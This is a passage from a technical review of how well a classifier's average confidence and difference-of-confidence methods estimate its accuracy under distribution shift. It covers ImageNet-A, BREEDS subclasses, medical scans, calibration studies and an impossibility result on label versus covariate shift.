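The paper doesn't explain the change, but the classifiers were different. Garg and colleagues had used a fully connected network at the end of its training. The 2026 researchers used a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, and included versions from earlier in training, which may have been less confident. Nobody has tested whether the network or the earlier versions made the difference. Because the error averaged 2.0 points over three targets, it averaged at most 6 points on any one of them, even house numbers, which look very little like handwritten digits. Confidence on house numbers must therefore have fallen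 about as far as accuracy. Three datasets and one kind of network are too little evidence to prefer AC for digits in general.

### Corruptions or natural shifts?

In the 2022 table, the estimates have larger errors on corruptions than on natural shifts for every dataset that has both, with raw and with scaled probabilities. The ResNet results show the same pattern. But in the 2021 experiments of Guillory and colleagues, plain DoC had larger errors on natural shifts than on either group of corruptions. In a 2026 paper, errors were larger on corruptions for full ImageNet but larger on natural shifts for the 200-class version.

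The average error depends largely on which datasets are included. Three of the four natural targets used for ImageNet in 2022 were versions of ImageNet-V2, which are ordinary photographs. If plain DoC was 3 points off on each of those and 15 points off on sketches, its average error would be 6 points. Counting ImageNet-V2 once instead of three times would raise that to 9 points without any change to the method or the network. In 2021, only half of the natural targets were versions of ImageNet-V2. The corruption averages also depend on the mix of mild and severe levels.

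The error also depends on the network. On corruptions of the 200-class ImageNet, replacing DenseNet-121 with ResNet-50 lowered the scaled error of plain DoC from 12.4 points to 8.6. On natural shifts, the same replacement lowered it only from 7.8 to 6.3. Changing the network therefore halved the difference in error between the two kinds of shift, even though the target data stayed the same.

A larger error also doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy is harder to predict under that shift, because errors tend to grow as accuracy falls further. In the 2021 experiments, accuracy fell further on the blur group than on natural shifts, yet plain DoC's error was only about an eighth of the drop on the blurs and nearly a third of the drop on the natural shifts. Garg and colleagues report errors without the matching drops in accuracy, so readers can't tell from their table whether the estimates were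 less reliable on corruptions or accuracy just fell further there.

Li and colleagues used confidence to estimate the F1 score of networks that outline an organ or a lesion on an MRI scan. The F1 score measures how well the outline overlaps the true one. For the prostate, uncorrected confidence was off by 12.7 points on scans that a program had altered in 83 ways, and by 18.9 on scans from other collections. For the heart, after subtracting the source gap, the error was larger on altered scans (17.4 points) than on scans from other sites (15.5). For brain lesions, the errors were 23.2 points on altered scans and 51.8 on scans from twelve other scanners. Testing the brain estimate only on altered copies of a hospital's own scans would therefore have understated its error on other scanners by more than half.

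## Unseen subpopulations and images selected for being misclassified

AC and plain DoC make their largest errors on photographs that people selected because a classifier misclassified them. On ImageNet-A, a dataset of such photographs, both estimates were nearly 50 points too high in 2021. They also do badly when the target contains kinds of objects absent from the training data, such as new breeds of dog, with errors of 20 to 30 points even after temperature scaling.

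### Photographs that fooled a classifier

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a dataset of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They downloaded candidates from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label their own pictures, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. From the rest, they kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, and picked clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the networks' filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions and 80 after the selection by hand.

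Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of these photographs correctly, which is roughly the accuracy ordinary classifiers achieve on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Classifiers made many of their mistakes on the selected photographs because they associated backgrounds with objects, such as snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

Confidence no longer predicts accuracy on images selected in this way, even if the classifier was perfectly calibrated before the selection. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on each of 1,000 photographs and gets 800 right. If someone keeps only the other 200, AC is still 0.8 but accuracy is zero. The same happens at every level of confidence, so no relation between confidence and accuracy learned on other data can hold for the selected photographs.

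Other networks also misclassify most ImageNet-A images. A ResNet-50 retrained from scratch got 2.2% right, VGG-19 got 2.1%, and the much deeper ResNet-152 got 6.1%.

### Estimates on ImageNet-A

Guillory and colleagues tested their twelve networks on ImageNet-A. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 86.5 points, compared with 47.6 for AC and 47.4 for plain DoC. AC and DoC gave nearly the same estimates because, on source data from the 200 classes, these networks' average confidence differed from their accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

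The methods with a regression did better or worse depending on the fitting shifts. The table gives their MAE in percentage points.

| Measure of shift | Fitted on noise and weather | Fitted on blur group | Fitted on natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence (fitted DoC) | 38.9 | 43.2 | 29.3 |
| Change in entropy | 52.4 | 53.7 | 37.1 |
| Fréchet distance | 71.3 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 73.8 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
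| Discriminator, A-proxy | 110.9 | 104.0 | 73.4 |

An error above 100 points is possible because a straight line can predict an accuracy below zero or above 100%.

Fitted DoC was the best method in every column, but its lines were far too shallow. Accuracy fell by 86.5 points and plain DoC missed 47.4 of them, so confidence fell by about 39 points. Accuracy therefore fell by 2.2 points for each point of confidence. The lines fitted on noise and weather predicted that accuracy would fall by about 48 points, or 1.2 per point of confidence. Those fitted on natural shifts did better because they were steeper, predicting a fall of about 57 points, or 1.5 per point of confidence. Even these lines would have put accuracy at around a third for networks that got only a few per cent right.

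These errors are for networks of the time, and newer designs are much more accurate on ImageNet-A. By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found accuracies of 22.4% for Res2Net-152 and 28.2% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many images raised its accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%. The filter removed photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so the less a network's mistakes resemble ResNet-50's, the closer ImageNet-A is to an ordinary hard dataset for that network. AC's error may shrink as accuracy rises, but only if confidence rises less than accuracy does.

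### New breeds of dog

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests networks on subclasses missing from their training data. It splits the subclasses at random, with no selection by a classifier. In its Living-17 benchmark, a network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. It learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and is tested on polar bears and brown bears. All the photographs come from ImageNet, so only the subclasses change, not how the photographs were collected.

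A ResNet-50's accuracy fell by between 29 and 46 points on the four datasets. It fell from 92.4% to 58.2% on Living-17 and from 88.1% to 41.8% on Nonliving-26, where the "truck" class changes from fire engines and pickups to tractors and forklifts.

People had much less trouble with the new subclasses than networks did. Santurkar and colleagues showed people examples from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort new images into the two groups. Their accuracy fell only slightly on new subclasses, and on Living-17 and Entity-30 the difference was within the margin of error. The best network was more accurate than people on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones.

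Retraining only the last layer on labelled images of the new subclasses raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on Living-17 from 58% to 86%. The earlier layers had therefore already learned most of the features needed to recognise the new animals. But confidence is computed from the last layer, whose weights had been fitted only to the old subclasses.

### AC and DoC on BREEDS

Garg and colleagues trained networks on all four datasets and estimated accuracy on familiar and new subclasses separately. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling. The second column is the number of subclasses of each class in the training data.

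| Dataset | Subclasses in training | AC, familiar | AC, new | Plain DoC, familiar | Plain DoC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 10.5 | 21.2 |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 | 25.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 2 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 15.6 | 29.3 |
| Living-17 | 2 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 10.1 | 25.7 |

New subclasses roughly doubled the error on three datasets and multiplied it by 2.5 on Living-17. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* found a similar doubling in 2026. Without temperature scaling, the errors were larger, and AC was off by 44 points on the new subclasses of Entity-30, almost as much as on ImageNet-A.

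The errors on new subclasses come partly from image corruption. Each column averages over 99 target datasets, nearly all of them corrupted, so a typical target in the "new" columns contains images of an unfamiliar breed with noise or blur added. The difference between the familiar and new columns better indicates how much error the new subclasses add, which is 11 to 16 points.

That difference was smallest on Entity-13, where the network had seen ten subclasses of each class, and largest on the two datasets where it had seen only two per class. More varied training data may therefore reduce the overestimate. Four datasets aren't enough to confirm this, because they also differ in the number of classes and in how broad each class is.

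### Refitting DoC on familiar subclasses

Garg and colleagues also tested whether a regression could correct the overestimate. They fitted DoC on labelled images of familiar subclasses under corruptions and natural shifts, then used the fitted line to estimate accuracy on new subclasses. They used robust regression instead of least squares so that a few unusual datasets wouldn't skew the line. They compared DoC with ATC, their threshold method, which needs no labelled shifted data. The table gives the MAE on new subclasses.

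| Dataset | Plain DoC | Fitted DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for Living-17, of 24.3, 13.7 and 10.1.)

Garg and colleagues present this as a failure of regression, since ATC did better without using the extra labels. ATC was ahead on three of the datasets, but fitted DoC did slightly better on Nonliving-26. The regression also removed between 39% and 61% of plain DoC's error, compared with about 31% on ImageNet's natural shifts in 2021. The fitted line therefore partly transferred, though it left errors of 9 to 18 points.

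The line carries over only partly, because a new breed affects confidence differently from a blur. Blurring removes detail from an image, and a classifier tends to become less confident as it becomes less accurate. A sharp photograph of a new breed, such as a papillon, keeps that detail, and the classifier may confidently mistake it for the wrong animal. Suppose a set of blurred photographs of familiar breeds has an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 55%, and a set of sharp photographs of new breeds has the same confidence but an accuracy of 40%. A line fitted on the blurred photographs predicts 55% for both. The new breeds lie below the line, like the third group in the earlier example with groups A and B. Garg and colleagues found this kind of gap between the lines for familiar and new subclasses in their plot for Living-17.

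If this explanation is right, the regression should remove the error caused by corruption and leave the error caused by new breeds. The results are roughly consistent with this. The regression removed 11 to 14 points of error on each dataset, and plain DoC's error on familiar subclasses, where corruption was the main problem, had been 10 to 16 points.

### Are such targets too artificial?

One could fairly object that nobody would use a classifier on data like these. No hospital collects only the X-rays that a classifier gets wrong, and a developer with photographs of four dog breeds would train on all four.

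The individual photographs in ImageNet-A aren't artificial. About 11% of the dragonfly pictures got through the networks' filter, so photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies were fairly common on an ordinary website, even if some were mislabelled or unclear. A dataset made up entirely of them is unnatural, but an ordinary test set already includes some. The source gap accounts for those, but the estimate goes wrong if their share rises. If images like those in ImageNet-A replaced a tenth of the usual ones, plain DoC's accuracy estimate would be about 5 percentage points too high. Their share could also rise because people trying to get forbidden images past a content filter will keep using the ones that work.

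New subclasses are an even more ordinary problem. Santurkar and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car in unexpected weather and a medical classifier used with different diagnostic equipment. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2018) adds a face classifier that a company trains on its employees, who include no children and few old people, and a construction vehicle classifier used on vehicle models released after it was trained.

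Li and Hoiem tested three cases of this kind with a ResNet-18. They trained one network to classify gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. They trained another to distinguish cats from dogs using 29 breeds and tested it on eight new ones. They trained a third to classify animals as mammals, birds, fish, or reptiles and amphibians, then tested it on new species. The table shows how the percentage of images misclassified and the calibration error, in points, changed from familiar to new images.

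| Task | Wrong answers | Calibration error | Calibration error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.8 → 14.7 | 1.3 → 10.9 | 0.4 → 8.7 |
| Cats and dogs | 1.6 → 9.5 | 1.0 → 7.8 | 0.4 → 6.0 |
| Animals | 10.4 → 29.1 | 4.8 → 18.7 | 1.2 → 11.8 |

They didn't test AC or DoC, but we can roughly estimate the errors of DoC from the table. If the unscaled network was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, its calibration error is about equal to its average confidence minus its accuracy. Under that assumption, average confidence on cats and dogs fell only from 99.4% to 98.3%, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 90.5%. Plain DoC would have estimated an accuracy of about 97%. By the same reasoning, its estimate would have been about 10 points too high on faces and 14 on animals. These errors are smaller than those on BREEDS, but the images had no added corruption and the tasks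 had only two or four classes.

Temperature scaling helped in all three cases, but the temperature that suited familiar images was too low for new ones. Li and Hoiem also tried raising the temperature for images that looked unfamiliar. When they tuned this method on familiar data, the best setting usually made no adjustment for unfamiliarity, because the data contained too few unfamiliar-looking images to learn from. When the tuning data included some labelled new images, the method worked well on faces. They recommend collecting a small labelled set from a different source. Fitting DoC on such a set would also be better than fitting it on blurred copies of the old images.

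New data do not always raise calibration error this much. In a fourth test, Li and Hoiem trained a network to find 20 kinds of object in one collection of Flickr photographs and tested it on another, which different people gathered at a different time. Calibration error rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 points. A hospital can often tell which of these cases is closer to its own without any diagnoses, because it usually knows its patients' ages and the make of its X-ray machines.

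## Why confidence falls less than accuracy

AC and plain DoC usually come out too high, and the explanation is an argument in three steps:

1. AC is too high when the target confidence gap is positive, and plain DoC is too high when the gap grows from source to target.
2. Distribution shift usually makes the gap grow.
3. Unlabelled target data do not reveal by how much.

Step 1 follows arithmetically from the error formulas given earlier. Step 2 is an observation about trained networks, with exceptions. Step 3 is a theorem, but it holds only if nothing is known about the kind of shift. If all three are true, someone using a classifier can expect its confidence to overestimate its accuracy but doesn't know by how much.

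### Measurements of the gap

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the binned calibration error described earlier on 80 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and 80 of ImageNet. The confidence gap can't be larger than this error, because overconfidence and underconfidence in different bins cancel in the gap but not in the calibration error. The table gives the quartiles of the calibration error over the corrupted datasets, in percentage points.

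| Classifier | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature-scaled | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of ten networks | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, raw | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, temperature-scaled | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet, ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with more severe corruption for every method tested. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error most where the error was already small. On CIFAR-10 it cut the lower quartile of the error by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%, and on ImageNet by 46% and 21%. The third task was predicting clicks on advertisements, with a shift simulated by replacing categories in the data with random ones. On that task, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7 points to 11.3.

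The same pattern appeared in later networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose under shift for every model tested, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, whose raw probabilities had not shown this trend. Scaling removes each network's general overconfidence or underconfidence, which can hide the effect of the shift.

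Calibration error has no sign, so none of these figures prove that confidence was too high. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) examined whether models were overconfident or underconfident by plotting accuracy against confidence for three older and three newer architectures on 95 corrupted ImageNet datasets, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six, though by much less in the newer ones.

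On ImageNet-V2, calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. The fall is consistent with step 2, because the newer networks started out underconfident. Their confidence minus accuracy was negative, so an increase brought it closer to zero. If nearly all of each network's miscalibration had the same sign, the sizes of these changes are also roughly the errors of plain DoC, which would overestimate accuracy by a few points for both generations.

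The most varied recent evidence on natural shifts comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as chest X-rays from a different hospital system, mammograms from other scanners and tissue slides with different staining. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were consistently better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. After a further test, they attributed the improvement to the earlier training rather than to model size.

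They also found that adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, was an easy way to improve calibration under shift. But this often made calibration worse on source data. That trade-off matters for DoC because equal changes in source and target confidence cancel out of its formula. If the textures lower confidence by the same amount everywhere, AC improves on the target but plain DoC doesn't change. The method would help plain DoC only if it made confidence fall further between source and target, and they report calibration error, not the size of that fall.

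### Wrong answers with high confidence

Simple arithmetic makes a growing gap likely. With accuracy $a$ and mean confidence $c_R$ on right answers and $c_W$ on wrong ones, as before, average confidence is

$$\text{AC} = a\,c_R + (1-a)\,c_W.$$

Suppose a shift turns some right answers into wrong ones but leaves $c_R$ and $c_W$ unchanged. AC then falls by only $c_R - c_W$ points for each point of accuracy lost. For example, suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy on source data, with a mean confidence of 93% on right answers and 63% on wrong ones. Its AC is 90%, so it has no confidence gap. If accuracy falls to 70%, AC falls only to 84%. For AC to reach 70% too, confidence within the two groups of answers would also have to fall, by 14 points on average.

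A classifier that became suitably hesitant on harder images would do exactly that. So the question is why trained networks don't become hesitant enough.

### Logits that keep growing

Confidence falls less than accuracy partly because of how networks are trained. Training usually minimises the same log loss as temperature scaling. With two classes, the loss on a correctly classified image is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the difference between the logits. The loss is 0.127 for a difference of 2, 0.018 for 4 and 0.0003 for 8, and it never reaches zero. So once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits, even if no prediction changes.

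Some answers on new images are wrong, and larger logits increase the loss on those answers. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, whose log loss on test images rose late in training while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. They say they can't claim that any of this is causal, but the explanation fits the formula.

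Large logits make the difference $c_R - c_W$ small by pushing confidence towards 100% on both right and wrong answers. Temperature scaling shrinks the logits, so its effect on plain DoC roughly measures how much this mechanism contributes. On ImageNet corruptions, scaling removed less than half of plain DoC's error. The classifier in the example above had no confidence gap on source data, and its AC still fell much too little. Something else must cause the error that remains after scaling.

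### Features that stop predicting the label

Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model in which a classifier has two input features. The first fully determines the label. The second is a shortcut that agrees with the label most of the time on source data, but at a lower or higher rate on target data. A classifier that used only the first feature would be perfectly accurate on both. But the earlier work they took the model from showed that linear classifiers also come to rely on the shortcut when trained on limited data or for a limited time.

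In terms of X-rays, the reliable feature could be the cloudiness of the lung and the shortcut a mark that one ward's machine prints on its images. Most patients in that ward have pneumonia, so the mark is a good clue at the old hospital. Let cloudiness $x$ be spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 for pneumonia, and between −1 and −0.1 for healthy lungs. Let $s$ be 1 if the image has the mark and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier's logit for pneumonia exceeds its logit for healthy lungs by

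$$4x + 2s.$$

When the mark agrees with the diagnosis, the two terms have the same sign, so the classifier is always right, with a mean confidence of 98%. When the mark disagrees, the terms have opposite signs, and the classifier is wrong if the magnitude of the cloudiness is below 0.5. Across all images where the mark disagrees, its accuracy is 56% and its mean confidence is 70%.

| Mark agrees with diagnosis | True accuracy | AC | Plain DoC |
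|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (source) | 95.6% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 60.0% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 98.3% |

Plain DoC overestimates accuracy by 7 points at a hospital where the mark is uninformative and agrees with the label half the time, and by more than 13 points at one where the mark is usually misleading. In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, AC and DoC also failed to track accuracy as the shortcut became more or less reliable. They attribute this to the classifier's poor calibration.

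Changing the temperature wouldn't solve the problem here. Accuracy differs by 44 points between images where the mark agrees and images where it disagrees. Mean confidence differs by 28 points at the current temperature, by 18 if all logits are doubled, and by no more than about 29 at any temperature. The classifier is less confident when its two clues conflict, but the drop is too small because it gives the mark a weight that was appropriate only at the old hospital.

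This account seems plausible for many natural shifts. For example, ImageNet classifiers associate snow with shovels, and a photograph of a shovel on grass lacks that clue. But the model is a linear classifier with only two features, so it shows how the gap can grow but not how much of the growth in a real network comes from shortcuts.

### Inputs far from the training data

A third explanation concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input.

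Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are only finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one and stays in it. From there on, each logit has the form

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + b_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed for that region. The difference between the largest logit and any other grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so confidence approaches 100%. If the difference is $0.5\alpha$ and there are two classes, confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights. Temperature scaling can't prevent it, because dividing the logits by $T$ only means that $\alpha$ has to be $T$ times as large.

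Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. To test images within the allowed range, they multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into that range. Ordinary networks still had over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

X-ray machines don't produce images like that, and the same paper's results on real images support the opposite conclusion. The table gives the networks' average confidence on their own test data and on unrelated datasets.

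| Trained on | Own test data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | Handwritten letters 82.1%, clothing 65.4%, grey photographs 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | House numbers 80.0%, CIFAR-100 76.4%, classrooms 73.8% |

Confidence fell in every case, but far less than accuracy. House numbers belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so accuracy on them would be zero, a drop of 91 points. Confidence fell by 15 points. This shift is more extreme than those on which people normally use AC, where every image belongs to one of the classifier's classes. But it suggests that distance from the training data alone doesn't explain the usual overestimate well, because the digit classifier's confidence fell furthest on the images least like digits. The classifier was more confident on handwritten letters, which resemble digits, than on photographs.

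### A different mix at the same confidence

The gap can also grow when no image is strange and the labelling rule stays the same, because a shift can change which inputs share a given confidence. This happened in Kivimäki and colleagues' circle simulation.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for calibration to carry over from source to target under covariate shift. At every confidence level, the inputs with that confidence must have the same average true probability of having the predicted label on source and target. The input distribution can otherwise change by any amount.

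In one example, inputs are numbers that centre on −0.5 in the source distribution and on 0.5 in the target. The classifier gives the first of two classes a probability of $1 - 0.25x^2$, while the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. At both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, the classifier's probability is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes $x = 1$ more common and $x = -1$ less common, but because the true probability is the same at both points, the calibration error at a confidence of 0.75 stays at 25 points. The error is also unchanged at every other confidence level, so covariate shift need not affect calibration.

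Under the condition of Dong and colleagues, a new mix of images could make the classifier either overconfident or underconfident, but there is a simple reason to expect overconfidence. Suppose the classifier has 90% confidence on a group of source images. Nine in ten are familiar, and it gets 95% of these right. The rest are difficult, and it gets 45% of them right. Its accuracy on the whole group is therefore 90%, so it is calibrated at this level. If difficult images become half of the group, accuracy drops to 70% and confidence is 20 points too high. If they disappear, accuracy rises to 95% and confidence is only 5 points too low.

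The images on which a network is overconfident are probably rare in its training data, because a network learns best from what it sees most often. If so, their share of the data can rise a lot but can't fall much, and a shift chosen at random is much more likely to make confidence too high than too low. There are exceptions, such as a hospital that stops receiving difficult cases.

### Why confidence falls at all

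*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why AC and DoC work as well as they do, despite the many reasons for confidence to stay high. It reports that a network's outputs tend to drift towards a constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. That prediction is close to the best one possible without using the input. For a classifier, this is the class frequencies in the training data, so with ten equally common classes, each would get a probability of 10%.

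A small model was trained to tell each dataset apart from the training data, as a measure of how unusual the dataset was. Over eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10, ImageNet-Rendition, ImageNet-Sketch, two of the BREEDS datasets and Amazon reviews, the main network's outputs were generally closer to the constant answer when the data were easier to tell apart.

The mechanism they propose has two parts:

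- Each layer of a trained network responds mainly to a few directions in the activations it receives, the ones that matter for training images. Activations from unusual images lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Kang and colleagues observed this shrinking in the later layers of networks that they tested on rotated digits and noisy photographs.
- As the signal shrinks, the network's output depends more on its *biases*, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When the researchers calculated the output with no signal at all, it nearly matched the class frequencies.

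Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a logit of 6 and the others 0. Its confidence is 98%. If the signal halves, the top logit drops to 3 and confidence falls to 69%. With a quarter of the signal, confidence is 33%, and with none it is 10%.

But a pure loss of signal would act like a higher temperature, lowering confidence without changing any predictions, so AC would underestimate accuracy. Accuracy falls because the activations also change direction and point to the wrong class. How AC compares with accuracy therefore depends on how much signal the network loses and how badly the shift misdirects the rest. AC usually overestimates accuracy, which suggests that misdirection has the larger effect. Kang and colleagues didn't compare the two effects, so this is an inference from their mechanism and from AC's errors.

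Plain difference of confidences (DoC) predicts accuracy better on blurred images than on new breeds of dog, partly because blur should weaken the signal, whereas a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed gives a strong signal that may point to the wrong animal.

If the inputs drifted far enough, the gap between confidence and accuracy could close completely. A network that gave ten equally common classes 10% each would have an AC of 10% and be right about 10% of the time. But this depends on how common each class is in the old and new data. If 60% of the old hospital's X-rays had no finding, a network that got no useful information from the new images would answer "no finding" every time with 60% confidence. Its accuracy would be the share of new patients with no finding, which may not be 60%.

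Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift, such as images altered to fool a network. They also acknowledge that they don't know which properties of a shift determine when the drift happens or how far it goes. A model's owner would need to know this to estimate the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence.

### Two hospitals with the same X-rays

Step 3 relies on the impossibility result of Garg and colleagues. They proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source distribution and the target inputs determine target accuracy if and only if they determine the target labelling rule, which is the probability of each label given the input. In that sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target.

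Half of the proof is immediate, because anyone who knows the inputs and the labelling rule can calculate any classifier's accuracy. For the other half, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two different labelling rules, A and B, that are both compatible with what the owner knows. Consider a classifier that answers 0 wherever A makes class 1 more likely than B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely. This classifier is wrong more often under A than under B on every input where the rules differ, so its accuracy is lower under A, even though everything the owner can see is the same under both rules.

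This can happen in an ordinary shift, such as moving a classifier from one hospital to another. Suppose X-rays are either cloudy or clear, and half of the patients at the old hospital have pneumonia. X-rays are cloudy for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of healthy patients. The classifier answers "pneumonia" for cloudy images, with 75% confidence, and "healthy" for clear ones, with 87.5% confidence. At the old hospital, its confidence on each type of image equals its accuracy.

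At two new hospitals, only 36% of X-rays are cloudy. At hospital A, cloudy X-rays are less common than before but indicate pneumonia just as often, which is covariate shift. At hospital B, pneumonia looks the same as before, but only 10% of patients have it. This is *label shift*, in which the classes change in frequency but not in appearance.

| | Old hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
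| Cloudy X-rays | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Pneumonia among cloudy X-rays | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Healthy among clear X-rays | 87.5% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| AC and plain DoC | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |

The unlabelled X-rays from A and B are identical, so any method that uses only those X-rays and the old hospital's data must give the same estimate for both. The AC and plain DoC estimates are exactly right at A but 11 points too high at B, where they rise while accuracy falls.

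Garg and colleagues use a similar pair, with bell curves instead of cloudy and clear images, and state that every classifier's accuracy differs between the two kinds of shift. This claim is too strong, because their derivation has a sign error. The classifier here would be equally accurate at A and B if cloudy X-rays had been as common among the sick as clear ones among the healthy, and the old hospital had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. The impossibility result doesn't depend on the error, since it requires only one classifier whose accuracy differs between the two.

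The condition attached to step 3 is that the owner knows nothing about the kind of shift. An owner who somehow knew that the shift was covariate shift could reweight the old results. Cloudy X-rays are 0.6 times as common as before and clear ones 1.6 times. At the old hospital, 45% of all X-rays were cloudy and correctly classified, and 35% were clear and correctly classified, so the new accuracy is

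$$0.6 \times 45\% + 1.6 \times 35\% = 83\%.$$

Under label shift, the owner would calculate from the share of cloudy X-rays that pneumonia is 0.2 times as common as before and good health is 1.8 times as common. The accuracy is then 0.2 × 45% + 1.8 × 35% = 72%. Either calculation is easy once the owner has decided which shift occurred, but the owner can't determine that from the X-rays.

The weights are harder to estimate for real photographs, which don't come in two kinds that one can count, and a new breed of dog has no counterpart in the source data to reweight. But AC and DoC average the confidences, which sometimes discards useful information in the unlabelled data. In the example with the mark, cloudiness determines the diagnosis at every hospital. Someone who knew this could find the accuracy by counting how often cloudiness and the mark disagree.

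### Is the overestimate systematic?

Confidence usually falls less than accuracy in trained networks under the shifts researchers have studied, but no theorem guarantees this. A classifier that gave the true probability of every label for every input would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, so its AC would be unbiased. The classifier in the cloudy X-ray example gave these true probabilities, so AC was exact at hospital A. Under label shift, AC can be too high or too low. If 90% of the new patients had pneumonia instead of 10%, AC would be 77% and accuracy 88%, so AC would be 11 points too low.

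Trained networks only approximate the true probabilities, and they learn to do so from source data. Training favours whatever works on that data, including shortcuts, and temperature scaling adjusts confidence to match accuracy on it. A change in the data is more likely to worsen this fit than to improve it, so we would expect confidence to overestimate accuracy. Most of the estimates that Rosenfeld and Garg checked were too high, but accuracy mostly fell on the benchmarks they used, since researchers build benchmarks to find out where classifiers fail.

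When the new data are easier than the old, plain DoC may well underestimate accuracy. In the example with the mark, accuracy changes by 1.6 points for every point of change in average confidence, in either direction. At a hospital where the mark always agrees with the diagnosis, plain DoC predicts 98.3% accuracy, while the true accuracy is 100%. Plain DoC errs because accuracy changes more than confidence does, and its estimates are usually too high because accuracy usually falls.

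Fitted DoC has no built-in direction at all. Suppose that accuracy falls by $\beta$ points on the target for every point that confidence falls, and that the fitted line has slope $b$ and no intercept. Then

$$\text{fitted DoC} - a_T = (\beta - b)(\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T).$$

When confidence has fallen, a fitted slope that is too shallow for the target makes the accuracy estimate too high, and one that is too steep makes it too low. The 2021 experiments seem to have produced both kinds of error. AC can also underestimate accuracy if the network is underconfident on source data, because its confidence can fall much less than its accuracy under shift and still be the lower of the two.

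## Classifiers that start out underconfident

Some recent image networks are less confident than they are accurate on source data, so their source gap is negative. On new data, AC can then underestimate accuracy while plain DoC overestimates it.

### Six networks on ImageNet

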